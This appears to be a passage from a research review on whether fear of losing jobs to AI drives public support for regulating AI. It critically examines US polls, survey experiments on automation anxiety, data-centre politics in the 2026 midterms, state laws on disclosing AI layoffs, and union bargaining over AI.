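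Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the federation's Tech Institute also backs several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, but that Congress has made little progress.

The AFL-CIO was testing support for its own programme, the Workers First Initiative on AI, and it called the results "a mandate to deliver". It also reported that people trusted unions more than employers or either political party to protect workers from AI. A poll can be honest even if its sponsor has an interest in the results, but the sponsor decides which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

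The published accounts don't entirely match. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* describes a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including 364 extra union members. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports 85% support for disclosure of monitoring and 79% for human oversight, both lower than the AFL-CIO's headline figures. The AFL-CIO drew on more than one survey, so the lower figures may come from a different sample or wording. Both are still large majorities, and Democrats and Republicans differ by only three to six points on some of the main protections.

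The question's wording probably matters more here than who was in the sample. Respondents can agree that workers should know when AI monitors them without giving anything up. Fewer might agree if the question mentioned a drawback, such as higher prices or slower hiring.

### Retraining, taxes and data centres

Working Families Power, an advocacy group that works with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to The New Republic, the pollsters defined "working class" by income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether a person had savings or other security to fall back on after losing a job. The respondents were therefore largely people for whom a layoff would be especially costly. Of those polled, 73% were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States, and 62% worried about effects on their own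 job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them.

The first three policies below are from Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, and the last is from The New Republic.

| Policy | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Free training or education for workers displaced by AI | Adaptive | 84% |
| Rules that make companies share gains from AI through pay, benefits or shorter hours | Workplace rule | 79% |
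| A tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for an unemployment fund | Restrictive and compensating | 69% |
| A pause in building data centres to study their effects | Restrictive | 60% |

Even in this worried group, more people wanted help for displaced workers than wanted to hold AI back. The tax is hard to classify because some people may like that it discourages firms from replacing workers, while others only want its revenue to help the unemployed. The pause may appeal to people who worry about their electricity bills rather than their jobs.

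In the sample, 84% supported free training and 73% were concerned about job losses, so at least 11% supported the training without being concerned. The share may be higher, because some concerned people may not have supported the training.

The pollsters also asked whether people agreed that AI should work for working people, and not just enrich billionaires while everyone else worries about their jobs. Again 73% agreed. This statement is a slogan, and people could agree with it because they dislike billionaires, without expecting AI to take any jobs. A fairer question would have paired it with an opposing statement, such as that companies should be free to use AI because it lowers prices. The sponsor also had a political purpose. Its spokesman said that candidates who neglected these concerns were missing an easy political win.

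### A job or an income

People often approve of every policy on a list if they can, so making them choose gives a better idea of what they want most. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans what the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses caused by AI. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), breaks down the answers by how people voted.

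| Group | New well-paid jobs | Money paid directly to people | No government action | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54% | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| Harris voters | 57% | 21% | 8% | 13% |
| Swing voters | 53% | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Trump voters | 51% | 13% | 22% | 15% |

The preference for jobs is large in every group, but some people may have chosen jobs because they would pay more. The jobs would be "good-paying", while the income support would cover only basic needs. Under the jobs option, the government would also promise to make jobs available, not to give one to everyone who lost work, so the 54% did not necessarily want a job guarantee.

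Another Blue Rose poll, of 12,000 Americans, compared a job guarantee directly with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It asked them to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that people preferred the guarantee overall. Middle-aged people were more evenly split than the young and the old. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the guarantee.

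Ramamurti concludes that Americans value the dignity and purpose of work, and he urges policymakers to explore a job guarantee. This fits the Elon University survey, in which most workers said paid work was very important to their identity. If most people think this way, even a basic income that replaced their whole wage would leave much of their fear in place.

But a guaranteed job might not provide that purpose. If machines did almost all paid work, the government might have to pay people for tasks that a machine could do better, and they might find this humiliating. A guarantee would also do little for people too ill to work. Many respondents may want both policies, but asking them to choose between the two doesn't show that.

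Another Blue Rose question was more one-sided. It asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs, even if this limited technology companies' profits, or encourage those companies to innovate, even if they eliminated American jobs. The first option won by 58% to 20%. The only downside it mentioned was limited profits for technology companies, while the second option required people to accept job losses. The result might have been much closer if the question had said that ordinary taxpayers would pay for the help. When Blue Rose asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers, it offered only a tax on the companies that profit most from AI (49%) and a tax on fortunes above $50 million (27%).

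### How much job fear could explain

If almost everyone supports regulation, people who fear for their jobs can't support it much more than others do. The largest possible gap between the two groups would arise if every fearful person supported it:

largest gap = (1 − share who support the policy) ÷ (1 − share who are fearful)

Suppose 10% of people fear for their jobs, about the share the Boston Fed found among American workers, and 90% want legal requirements for AI, as in Germany. Support among fearful people can then exceed support among everyone else by at most 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 11 points. In a survey of 1,500 people, only about 150 would be fearful, so a real gap half that size would be hard to tell from chance. Opinion is more divided on whether AI is developing too fast (64% say it is), so the gap on that question could be as large as 40 points.

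A researcher who wants to know whether job fear matters should therefore ask about policies that divide people. Automation taxes are a better test than "regulation", and the substituters did stand out in their support for them. But Borwein and colleagues measured beliefs about AI and policy preferences in the same survey, so the beliefs may not have caused the preferences. A person who distrusts big companies may both expect them to replace workers and want them taxed. People may also have wanted to restrict AI before they formed those beliefs.

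Comparisons between people could also miss an effect that almost everyone shares. If all Americans expected AI to destroy jobs and wanted regulation for that reason, a poll would have no unworried group to compare them with. To detect the effect, researchers would have to change some people's expectations but not others'.

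## Whether job fear causes support for regulation

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have tried to change how much people worry about automation and then asked them which policies they wanted. In most of these experiments, people who read a warning about job losses wanted much the same policies as people who did not. Fear of losing work may not affect opinions about policy, or the warnings may not have frightened anyone.

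### From information to fear, and from fear to policy

A forecast of job losses can raise support for regulation through personal job fear only if it makes people more afraid for their own jobs and the added fear then changes what they want from government. The overall effect is roughly the product of the two changes:

change in support ≈ change in fear × change in support per point of fear

Suppose each one-point rise in the perceived probability of job loss increases support for an automation tax by 0.4 percentage points. An article that raises the average perceived probability from 20% to 25% should then increase support by 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. The table compares this article with three other invented cases.

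| What people see | Change in fear | Change in support per point of fear | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast they ignore | 0 points | 0.4 | 0 points |
| A mildly worrying article | 5 points | 0.4 | 2 points |
| An alarming demonstration | 20 points | 0.4 | 8 points |
| An alarming demonstration, if fear doesn't affect policy views | 20 points | 0 | 0 points |

If people ignore a forecast of job losses, it won't change their support for regulation, even if fear strongly affects that support. The mildly worrying article might also appear to have no effect when it has a small one. With 1,000 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about four percentage points, so researchers would usually miss a real effect of two points.

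Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking people about their own jobs again after they read the information. They can then estimate the effect of fear by dividing the change in support by the change in fear. If the information raises fear by 20 points and support by 8, each point of fear seems to add 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 points of support. This estimate is valid only if the information changes support through fear alone, and not also through other reactions such as anger at technology companies.

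The formula can also fail because it multiplies averages. Suppose an article raises fear by 10 points among half of its readers, whose opinions on the tax don't depend on fear. Each point of fear would raise support by 0.8 points among the other half, but the article doesn't make them more afraid. On average, fear rises by 5 points and each point raises support by 0.4 points, so the formula predicts a 2-point rise in support. The actual rise is zero because the article frightened only the readers whose opinions don't depend on fear.

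### Warnings about jobs in general

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three of the earliest experiments, described in her 2019 paper "No Rage Against the Machines". She gave Americans evidence that automation threatened jobs more than immigration or trade did. People who opposed immigration and trade still opposed them afterward (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019), and greater awareness of automation did not raise support for policies to prepare workers for it (Berkman Klein Center, *No rage against machines*, 2019).

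The information did have some effect on beliefs. Ladreit (2022) writes in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* that Zhang's respondents corrected their views of the threat automation posed to American jobs. This means their societal job fear changed, but not necessarily their personal job fear.

Ladreit measured both kinds of fear in a survey of 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022. Everyone read a short news-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workforce. The control group's version gave no reason for the layoffs. In the other version, the company was replacing workers with machines. A third group read the automation article after learning that the World Bank ranked the US government among the most effective in the world. Because the control group also read about layoffs, the experiment isolated the effect of blaming them on automation.

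People who read that machines were to blame viewed technology's effect on American workers slightly more negatively, by 0.083 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Their view of its effect on their own job or career worsened by 0.031, too little to rule out chance. Ladreit concludes that people became more anxious about the country but did not feel personally threatened. But the two changes are fairly close, and chance could explain the difference between them.

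The automation article had no clear effect on support for policy. It changed support for retraining and financial help by 0.002 standard deviations, for taxing and regulating firms by 0.03, and for tariffs and limits on immigration by −0.03. About three-quarters of the control group already supported retraining and financial help, which left less room for an increase.

These results are weak evidence that fear has no effect, because the article raised worry about American jobs by only 0.083 standard deviations. Even if a rise of one standard deviation in worry increased support for regulating firms by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong link, the article would have increased support by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Ladreit designed the survey to detect effects of 0.13 or more. To detect 0.04 reliably, it would have needed more than 9,000 people in each group, about nine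 times as many as it had.

Zhang returned to the question in March 2024 with Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, in an experiment on 2,440 US adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). They told three randomly chosen groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, and gave each group a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts said experts predicted that machines could replace workers including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

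Menon and Zhang found that a threat that felt closer generally didn't worry people more. People who read any of the three forecasts were, on average, modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. But they did not become more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation, and they barely changed their estimates of when jobs would disappear.

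Only the forecast for 2060 raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a forecast of mass job losses within two years. The result could also be due to chance. Each group had only about 610 people, if the four were roughly equal in size, and worry did not differ significantly between readers of the 2026 forecast and readers of the later ones.

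Unlike many similar studies, this one directly measured support for limiting automation. Its results suggest that telling people about an expert's prediction is a poor way to win support for such limits. But the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when they would lose their jobs, so they were a weak test of whether someone who really expected to lose their job would want AI restricted.

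### Reassurance about robots

If fear of losing work raises demand for government action, reassuring people should lower that demand. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) tested this in a February and March 2019 survey of 5,147 people in the United States and Germany. Respondents were aged 18 to 55 and had a job or were looking for one. One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited research on robots in 17 countries that found no overall loss of working hours.

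Readers' worry about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to being less worried than about 56% of it. Fear for their own jobs also fell a little, but the change was not statistically significant. A second text, about robots shifting work from less skilled to more skilled people, had little effect on any of these beliefs, probably because most people already expected unskilled workers to suffer.

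Arntz and colleagues found that expecting higher unemployment and fearing for one's own job were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1. So information that changes people's expectations for the economy may have little effect on their sense of their own risk.

On average, the reassuring text did not change support for redistribution, anti-poverty measures, or help for the unemployed. But this average combined opposite changes among people who began with different beliefs about the future of human work.

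| Belief before reading | Worry about unemployment | Demand for policies to help people |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will make human work less valuable | Fell | No change |
| Technology will make little difference | Fell | Rose somewhat |
| Technology will make human work more valuable | No change | Fell |

The optimists wanted less help from government, although their expectations about unemployment had not changed. They may have been responding to something else in the text, since they also became less worried about skilled workers and graduates. The pessimists became less worried but wanted the same policies as before. A formula based on averages would not capture either response.

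The rise in the middle group suggests that reassurance can sometimes increase demand for policy. Arntz and colleagues speculate that people who think a problem is too big for governments to solve may see more point in government help once the problem seems smaller. If so, very frightened people might want less help than moderately frightened ones. However, the survey covered only policies to help people, not policies to slow technology, and someone who thinks retraining is hopeless against mass automation may still want the automation stopped.

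Four weeks later, Arntz and colleagues contacted the American participants again, and about three-quarters answered. People who had read the reassuring text had not gone back to their earlier views. But something unforeseen seems to have affected the control group, so comparing the two groups could not show whether the effect had lasted.

### A number for the worker's own occupation

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) gave workers a figure about automation in their own occupation, whereas general news leaves workers to decide whether it applies to them. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They first asked respondents to estimate their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35%.

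A random half then saw an average job-loss probability for people in similar work, next to their own answer. Golin and Rauh told some of them that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it was the opinion of workers like themselves. All the figures were averages of workers' guesses in a 2020 survey, which Oxford economists had analysed. The stated source made little difference.

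The figure was bad news for people who had estimated a lower risk and good news for those who had estimated a higher one. For example, a cashier who put the risk at 10% and saw a figure of 60% got bad news, with a gap of 50 points. Golin and Rauh compared the people who saw a figure with a control group of workers who saw none, adjusting for factors including their original estimates, occupation, income and personality.

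People who received very bad news, with a gap of at least 50 points, wanted an average income tax rate about 4 points higher. They rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. They also wanted a basic income roughly twice as high, although this estimate is sensitive to people who had wanted none. They did not become more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Good news did not clearly reduce support for redistribution, though very good news seems to have reduced support for spending on training and income support.

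Golin and Rauh provide the best evidence here that telling people about their own risk can change the policies they want, but they did not report asking workers to estimate their risk again afterwards. A worker who answered 10% and was then shown 60% might have raised their estimate to 50%, to 15% or not at all.

The estimated effect of fear depends on that missing number. Before anyone saw a figure, workers who were certain of losing their job wanted more redistribution than workers who saw no risk, by 0.87 standard deviations after adjustment. A 100-point gap between the figure and a worker's own estimate raised support by 0.22, about a quarter as much. If workers moved their estimates a quarter of the way towards the figure, fear could explain the whole original difference. If they moved all the way, fear would explain only about a quarter of it, and something else, such as political outlook,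 would have to explain the rest.

Most of the policies in the study would compensate people. The closest to a restriction was a tax on income generated by robots, which people wanted to be 2.1 points higher for a 100-point gap. The rate they wanted did not clearly rise as the news got worse, and some may have wanted the tax to raise money rather than slow automation. So the study supports a link between fear and redistribution much better than one between fear and regulation.

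Researchers have since begun similar work on AI. A conference paper listed for April 2026, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk AI poses to their own jobs and measures the effect on their economic anxiety and policy views. This design covers both steps, but the conference summary does not include results. An Italian experiment, *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, was scheduled to run from September 2025 to May 2026. Participants read a paragraph of about 80 words on AI and work, then give their views on unemployment benefits, minimum income, training and hiring incentives. These are mostly ways to help workers, so the results may reveal little about support for restricting AI.

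### Watching AI do the work

In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers a video of a language model performing the core task that people in their occupation do most often. A translator, for example, might watch it translate a page. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

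If the videos raised support for these restrictions, as one would expect from a threat to people's own work, they had an effect that Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not. One reason could be that a video requires less trust. A paralegal who watches a model summarise a contract can judge the summary herself, while a nurse who reads that AI will replace nurses by 2030 has to believe the expert, the date and the claim about nursing.

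Watching a video of AI doing their main task also makes it harder for workers to assume that it threatens only other people's jobs. This fits Hartley and colleagues' finding that more fearful users of AI were more likely to use it for programming and technology design, and less likely to use it for writing. But a successful demonstration could exaggerate the danger. The video doesn't show a paralegal the contracts that the model gets wrong, or the phone calls and arguments with clients that fill the rest of her day.

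The videos may also have changed opinions without making anyone more afraid of losing work. The nurse might watch a chatbot advise a patient and want rules because the advice could be dangerous. Concern about safety could also explain why support for regulation changed but support for redistribution did not, although it is a less natural reason to want an automation tax. In their brief account, Battiston and colleagues do not report whether workers' fear for their own jobs rose, how many people took part or how large the effects were, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from fear.

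Seeing AI in action does not always make people want to limit it. In Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became less inclined to limit AI. They may have seen AI as helpful because they were using it themselves, whereas Anelli's participants watched it do the main part of their own job.

An earlier survey makes the result of the video experiment more plausible. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people who were concerned about technology at work supported slowing it down. Both its experiment and its comparisons between people supported this finding, but there was little evidence that concerned people wanted more compensation. Most respondents viewed new workplace technology positively, however, and few wanted to slow it.

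Golin and Rauh found nearly the reverse, a rise in support for redistribution. The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Golin and Rauh gave people hardly any way to ask for slower automation, so workers who wanted it had to choose among taxes, benefits and training. But that may not fully explain the difference, because people in both Aina Gallego's earlier survey and the video experiment could choose help as well as restrictions, and support for help did not clearly rise in either. Gallego worked on both studies, so a similar experiment by an unconnected team would be a valuable check.

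### Fairness and blame

People may fear losing their jobs and still think employers have the right to automate. Ladreit asked participants to choose between saying that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, and saying that there should be limits on how many jobs firms can automate. In the control group, 35.7% said firms were justified. The share was 4.2 percentage points higher among participants who read that machines had caused the layoffs, and they considered the layoffs no more unfair than the control group did.

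The alternative was a limit on automation, so the article seems to have reduced support for restriction while making people slightly more worried about American jobs. Readers who knew the reason for the layoffs may have thought the company had a sensible motive, while the control group could imagine greed or bad management.

According to Ladreit, the political scientist Nicole Wu found the opposite result, with a similar news story increasing demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. The difference may be due to the control groups. Wu's control group did not read about layoffs, so some of the effect could be a reaction to job losses, whatever their cause. Ladreit's control group read about the same layoffs, so only the cause differed.

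How a story presents automation may affect support for policy more than how frightening the story is. Golin and Rauh cite a 2021 experiment by Karen Jeffrey in which language that emphasised unfairness increased support for redistribution. Appeals to fairness could also persuade people who do not fear for their own jobs, such as a retired teacher who thinks a profitable company should not dismiss its staff. Support for policy would then rise without any increase in personal job fear.

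People also react differently to job loss from trade than to job loss from automation. Ladreit describes an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik that presented Americans with several causes of job loss. Foreign trade led to strong demand for protection from imports, while automation had relatively small effects on demand for either protection or financial help. Workers who lose the same wage may therefore want very different policies, depending on why they think they lost their jobs.

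In *Misattributed blame* (2022), Wu argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause and so demand policies that do little to help them. For example, a machinist whose job went to a robot may want a tariff, which would not bring the job back. If this happens often, fear caused by automation could raise support for limits on trade or immigration without changing support for regulating technology.

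Ladreit looked for confusion about the cause of job losses among people who said they had lost a job to a robot. In the control group, these people favoured restricting immigration more than others did, by 0.42 standard deviations. In the group that read that automation had caused the layoffs, the difference was 0.16 and not statistically significant. Ladreit takes this as evidence that such confusion partly explains hostility to immigration and trade.

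The evidence for that explanation is weak. The fall from 0.42 to 0.16 has a margin of error of about 0.35, so it could be due to chance. People who said a foreign worker had displaced them supported limits on immigration about as strongly after reading about automation (0.26) as in the control group (0.25). Zhang's respondents also did not change their views on immigration and trade after learning about automation, perhaps because those views had more to do with culture or party than with jobs.

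Opinions about factory robots may not carry over to generative AI. A food company pays for its packing machine, which was not built from copies of the packers' work. Many of the British novelists in Collett's survey thought AI companies had trained models on their books without permission or payment. A writer might therefore accept automation in general and still consider this kind unfair. None of the fairness experiments tested the effect of that difference.

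### Short texts about older technology

The table sets out what each experiment found about fear and about the two main kinds of policy.

| Experiment | Worry about jobs in general | Fear for own job | Support for restricting technology or firms | Support for help or redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladreit | Rose slightly | No clear change | No clear change for taxes and regulation; fell for limits on robots | No clear change |
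| Arntz and colleagues, reassuring text | Fell | No clear change | Not asked | No change on average |
| Menon and Zhang, all forecasts | Rose modestly | Expected dates barely changed | No change | No change |
| Golin and Rauh | Not reported | Not asked again | Small rise for a robot tax | Rose after bad news |
| Anelli and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Changed | No change |

None of these results shows that a measured rise in people's fear for their own jobs led them to support restricting AI. The general warnings did not change policy views, but they barely raised that fear in the first place. Policy views did change when the information was about people's own occupations, which suggests that personal job fear can affect them. The evidence on restrictive policy comes mainly from the videos and Gallego's earlier work. It makes a causal link plausible, but it cannot show how strong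 the link is or how much of the public's support for regulation it explains.

Most of the experiments also concern earlier technology. Zhang, Arntz and colleagues, Golin and Rauh, and Ladreit all collected their data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An accountant who read about machines in a food factory had little reason to worry about her own job, but she might react very differently to a current model that can prepare a set of accounts. The first step could therefore be larger today.

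The effect measured in an experiment could also be smaller than the true effect, because most Americans already expect AI to reduce jobs, and a new article predicting losses would tell them little. If years of such news have already made people more afraid and more willing to restrict AI, an experiment would miss that change, because it would be present both in people who read the article and in those who didn't.

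Reading a warning for a few minutes may also affect people differently from worrying about their jobs for months. Someone who sees colleagues leave over that time can talk to a union, follow a bill or decide whom to blame. Arntz and colleagues' follow-up after four weeks was inconclusive, so a warning's lasting effect could be larger or smaller than the effect researchers measure at the end of a survey.

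## From opinion to strikes, petitions and votes

Someone who worries for months about losing work to AI has time to act on it, but may still do nothing that an employer or government would notice. The worry has to be strong enough that people will change their vote or give up a day's pay to strike. Somebody has to organise them, for example by calling a meeting or paying for advertisements, and a party or union has to offer a remedy they can vote for or bargain over. A frightened bookkeeper whose office has no union, and whose candidates for Congress never mention AI and jobs, can do little except complain to her friends or learn a new skill.

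### Many promises and few signatures

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 to measure how much of the public's worry turns into action. In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The others first read one of three statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

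The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The petitions were real petitions on Change.org, and each matched one of the statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one: 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

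Some of them may have lost patience, because the link to the petition came on the last screen of the survey. Signing also meant leaving an anonymous survey for a public website. But these are small obstacles compared with going on strike. The researchers calculate that 3% of the US population would be 6.8 million signatures, though a real campaign can't show every American a link right after they have spent time thinking about AI. Only 36% of those who signed chose the pessimistic petition, which was devoted to protecting workers, so about 1% of the sample signed it.

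The pessimistic statement made people want intervention, but when Battiston and colleagues asked them how likely they were to lose their own jobs to technology within five years, the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The statement also had little effect on which remedies people preferred. All three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and to a similar degree, although readers of the pessimistic one were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to want a tax on robots.

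The effect didn't last either. A couple of months later the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in their policy views. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had fallen, so people had other political events to think about.

### Why parties held back

In 2024, parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI in their programmes or on social media, and Battiston and colleagues think they had good reasons. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, but reading optimistic or pessimistic statements about AI mostly moved people towards the middle. The pessimistic statement had the most effect on optimists' job worries, while the optimistic one changed pessimists' minds. Centre-left parties would normally offer redistribution, but warnings about AI didn't increase support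 for it any more than praise of AI did. Nobody knew who would win or lose from AI in the long run, so no party could be sure which voters to court.

In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) point out that Andrew Yang built his 2020 US presidential campaign around technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. Yang had an organisation and proposed a basic income as a remedy, but the issue wasn't salient to voters.

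Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but their petition results support this less well than they seem to. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. A party campaigning against AI would use something like the pessimistic statement, which made no clear difference. The experiment therefore gives such a party little reason to expect a gain and hardly any reason to fear a loss.

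### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, American parties were no longer silent, at least about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. In the 3 November elections, Democrats took control of Congress and won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 wanted stronger rules or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported a ban or a temporary halt to building.

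Voters also decided on data centres directly, approving 40 of 41 measures to limit them, according to *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026). *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) puts the count at 46 of 47. Most of the measures were local, in Ohio and Illinois, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026).

Few of the reported campaign messages were about losing work. In Texas, the new agriculture commissioner said ranchers everywhere had told him they were afraid for their water. The Democrat who won a Senate seat in South Carolina accused her opponent, "Data Center Darline", of caring more about data centres than about the cost of living. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisement accused his opponent of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires. President Trump did talk about employment,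 defending data centres in a speech because "the jobs are enormous" (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*).

Exit polls give different impressions of how much data centres mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, while ABC News says they weren't among the top issues for most. Both can be right, because a voter asked about data centres may call them a major factor and still care more about prices. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, so party mattered more to them than this issue.

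It is hard to tell whether anyone lost a seat because of AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classes 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication as "AI boosters", by the magazine's own scorecard. But if boosters were just as common among the Republicans who kept their seats, the losses may only reflect a bad year for the party. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, also lost. The money evidently didn't save them, though it may have gone to candidates who were already in trouble. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground races (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained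 edge*, 2026), but voters who trust a party on one issue often chose it because of another.

Battiston and colleagues' account of cautious parties no longer fits data centres, but it still fits jobs fairly well. Newsweek's scorecard rates every member of Congress on five subjects, and a member's party predicted their position only on data centres. The average Republican and the average Democrat had similar ratings on jobs and the economy.

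Data centres are also much easier to organise against than job losses. They need land, water, power and usually permission from a local authority, so opponents know which meeting to attend. Levy describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups. In New Jersey, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026), hundreds of people came to a planning meeting and got a project cancelled. A firm doesn't need the council's permission to stop hiring junior accountants, and the graduates it would have hired don't know one another.

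### Laws on AI layoffs

The laws that deal directly with AI and jobs mostly require employers to disclose information. The table's details on layoffs come mainly from Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Employers state whether AI played a part in layoffs | In force since 2025 |
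| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices cover links to AI, and employers tell applicants when they use AI in hiring | In force since October |
| California SB 951 | Employers disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and the state publishes quarterly totals | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor | Still before Congress |
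| Ratepayer Protection Act | Consumers and small businesses don't pay for grid upgrades that data centres need | Failed in Congress |

None of these measures would prevent a layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that SB 951 leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged.

Even disclosure may not achieve much. In the first year of New York's rule, no employer cited AI in a layoff notice. Either AI wasn't causing layoffs there or employers weren't reporting it, though many employers have named AI when announcing job cuts to the public. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that a checkbox would achieve little without clear guidance.

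Reliable layoff notices could affect politics, because people can't blame AI for a layoff if they don't know it was the cause. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. Many more said their employer had restructured or eliminated their role, which could have happened with or without AI.

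California went further on dismissals. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that other laws in the same package forbid employers to rely solely on AI to discipline or fire someone, and bar lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Of all these measures, the rule for lawyers comes closest to reserving work for people, though it covers one well-organised profession in one state.

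Automation taxes have made less progress. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, reports that most of the labour bills in a dataset of state AI bills from the previous three years dealt with surveillance or automated decisions. It adds that no state or federal bill had yet proposed populist measures for mass job loss. The more radical ideas came from AI companies. OpenAI suggested a robot tax and a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and Anthropic floated a tax on computing power. In June, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported that officials in Washington were considering government stakes in AI firms.

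Job loss is only one of the concerns behind the most restrictive AI proposal in Congress. On 1 December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency, though only the president can declare one, and asked for a law to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Giella reports that Sanders listed job security among several threats but was most concerned about the future of humanity. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he plans to try again in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him.

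### What nurses and chip workers could bargain with

People can also put pressure on an employer directly. Nurses at 17 hospitals run by the American company HCA won a contract that gives them a say in how the hospitals introduce new technology for patient care. The AI Daily Brief reports that Hannah Drummond, a nurse who helped win the contract, wants strict controls on AI in hospitals rather than a ban, because everything else that reaches a patient has gone through rigorous testing. The nurses' demand was partly about safety, and having a say in how a hospital uses a tool doesn't guarantee anyone's job.

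The nurses had some advantages. A hospital can't treat patients without them, and a chatbot can't turn someone over in bed or put in a drip. They could also make a demand about patients rather than their own pay, which the public is likely to support.

Workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea threatened to strike for a larger share of the company's profits from the AI boom. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that a rival, SK Hynix, had already offered its workers a better profit-sharing deal. Samsung's revenue in the previous year was equal to more than 12% of South Korea's GDP, and the country's stock market rose when Samsung and its workers reached an agreement. Axios doesn't give the terms, including how much of the profit the workers got.

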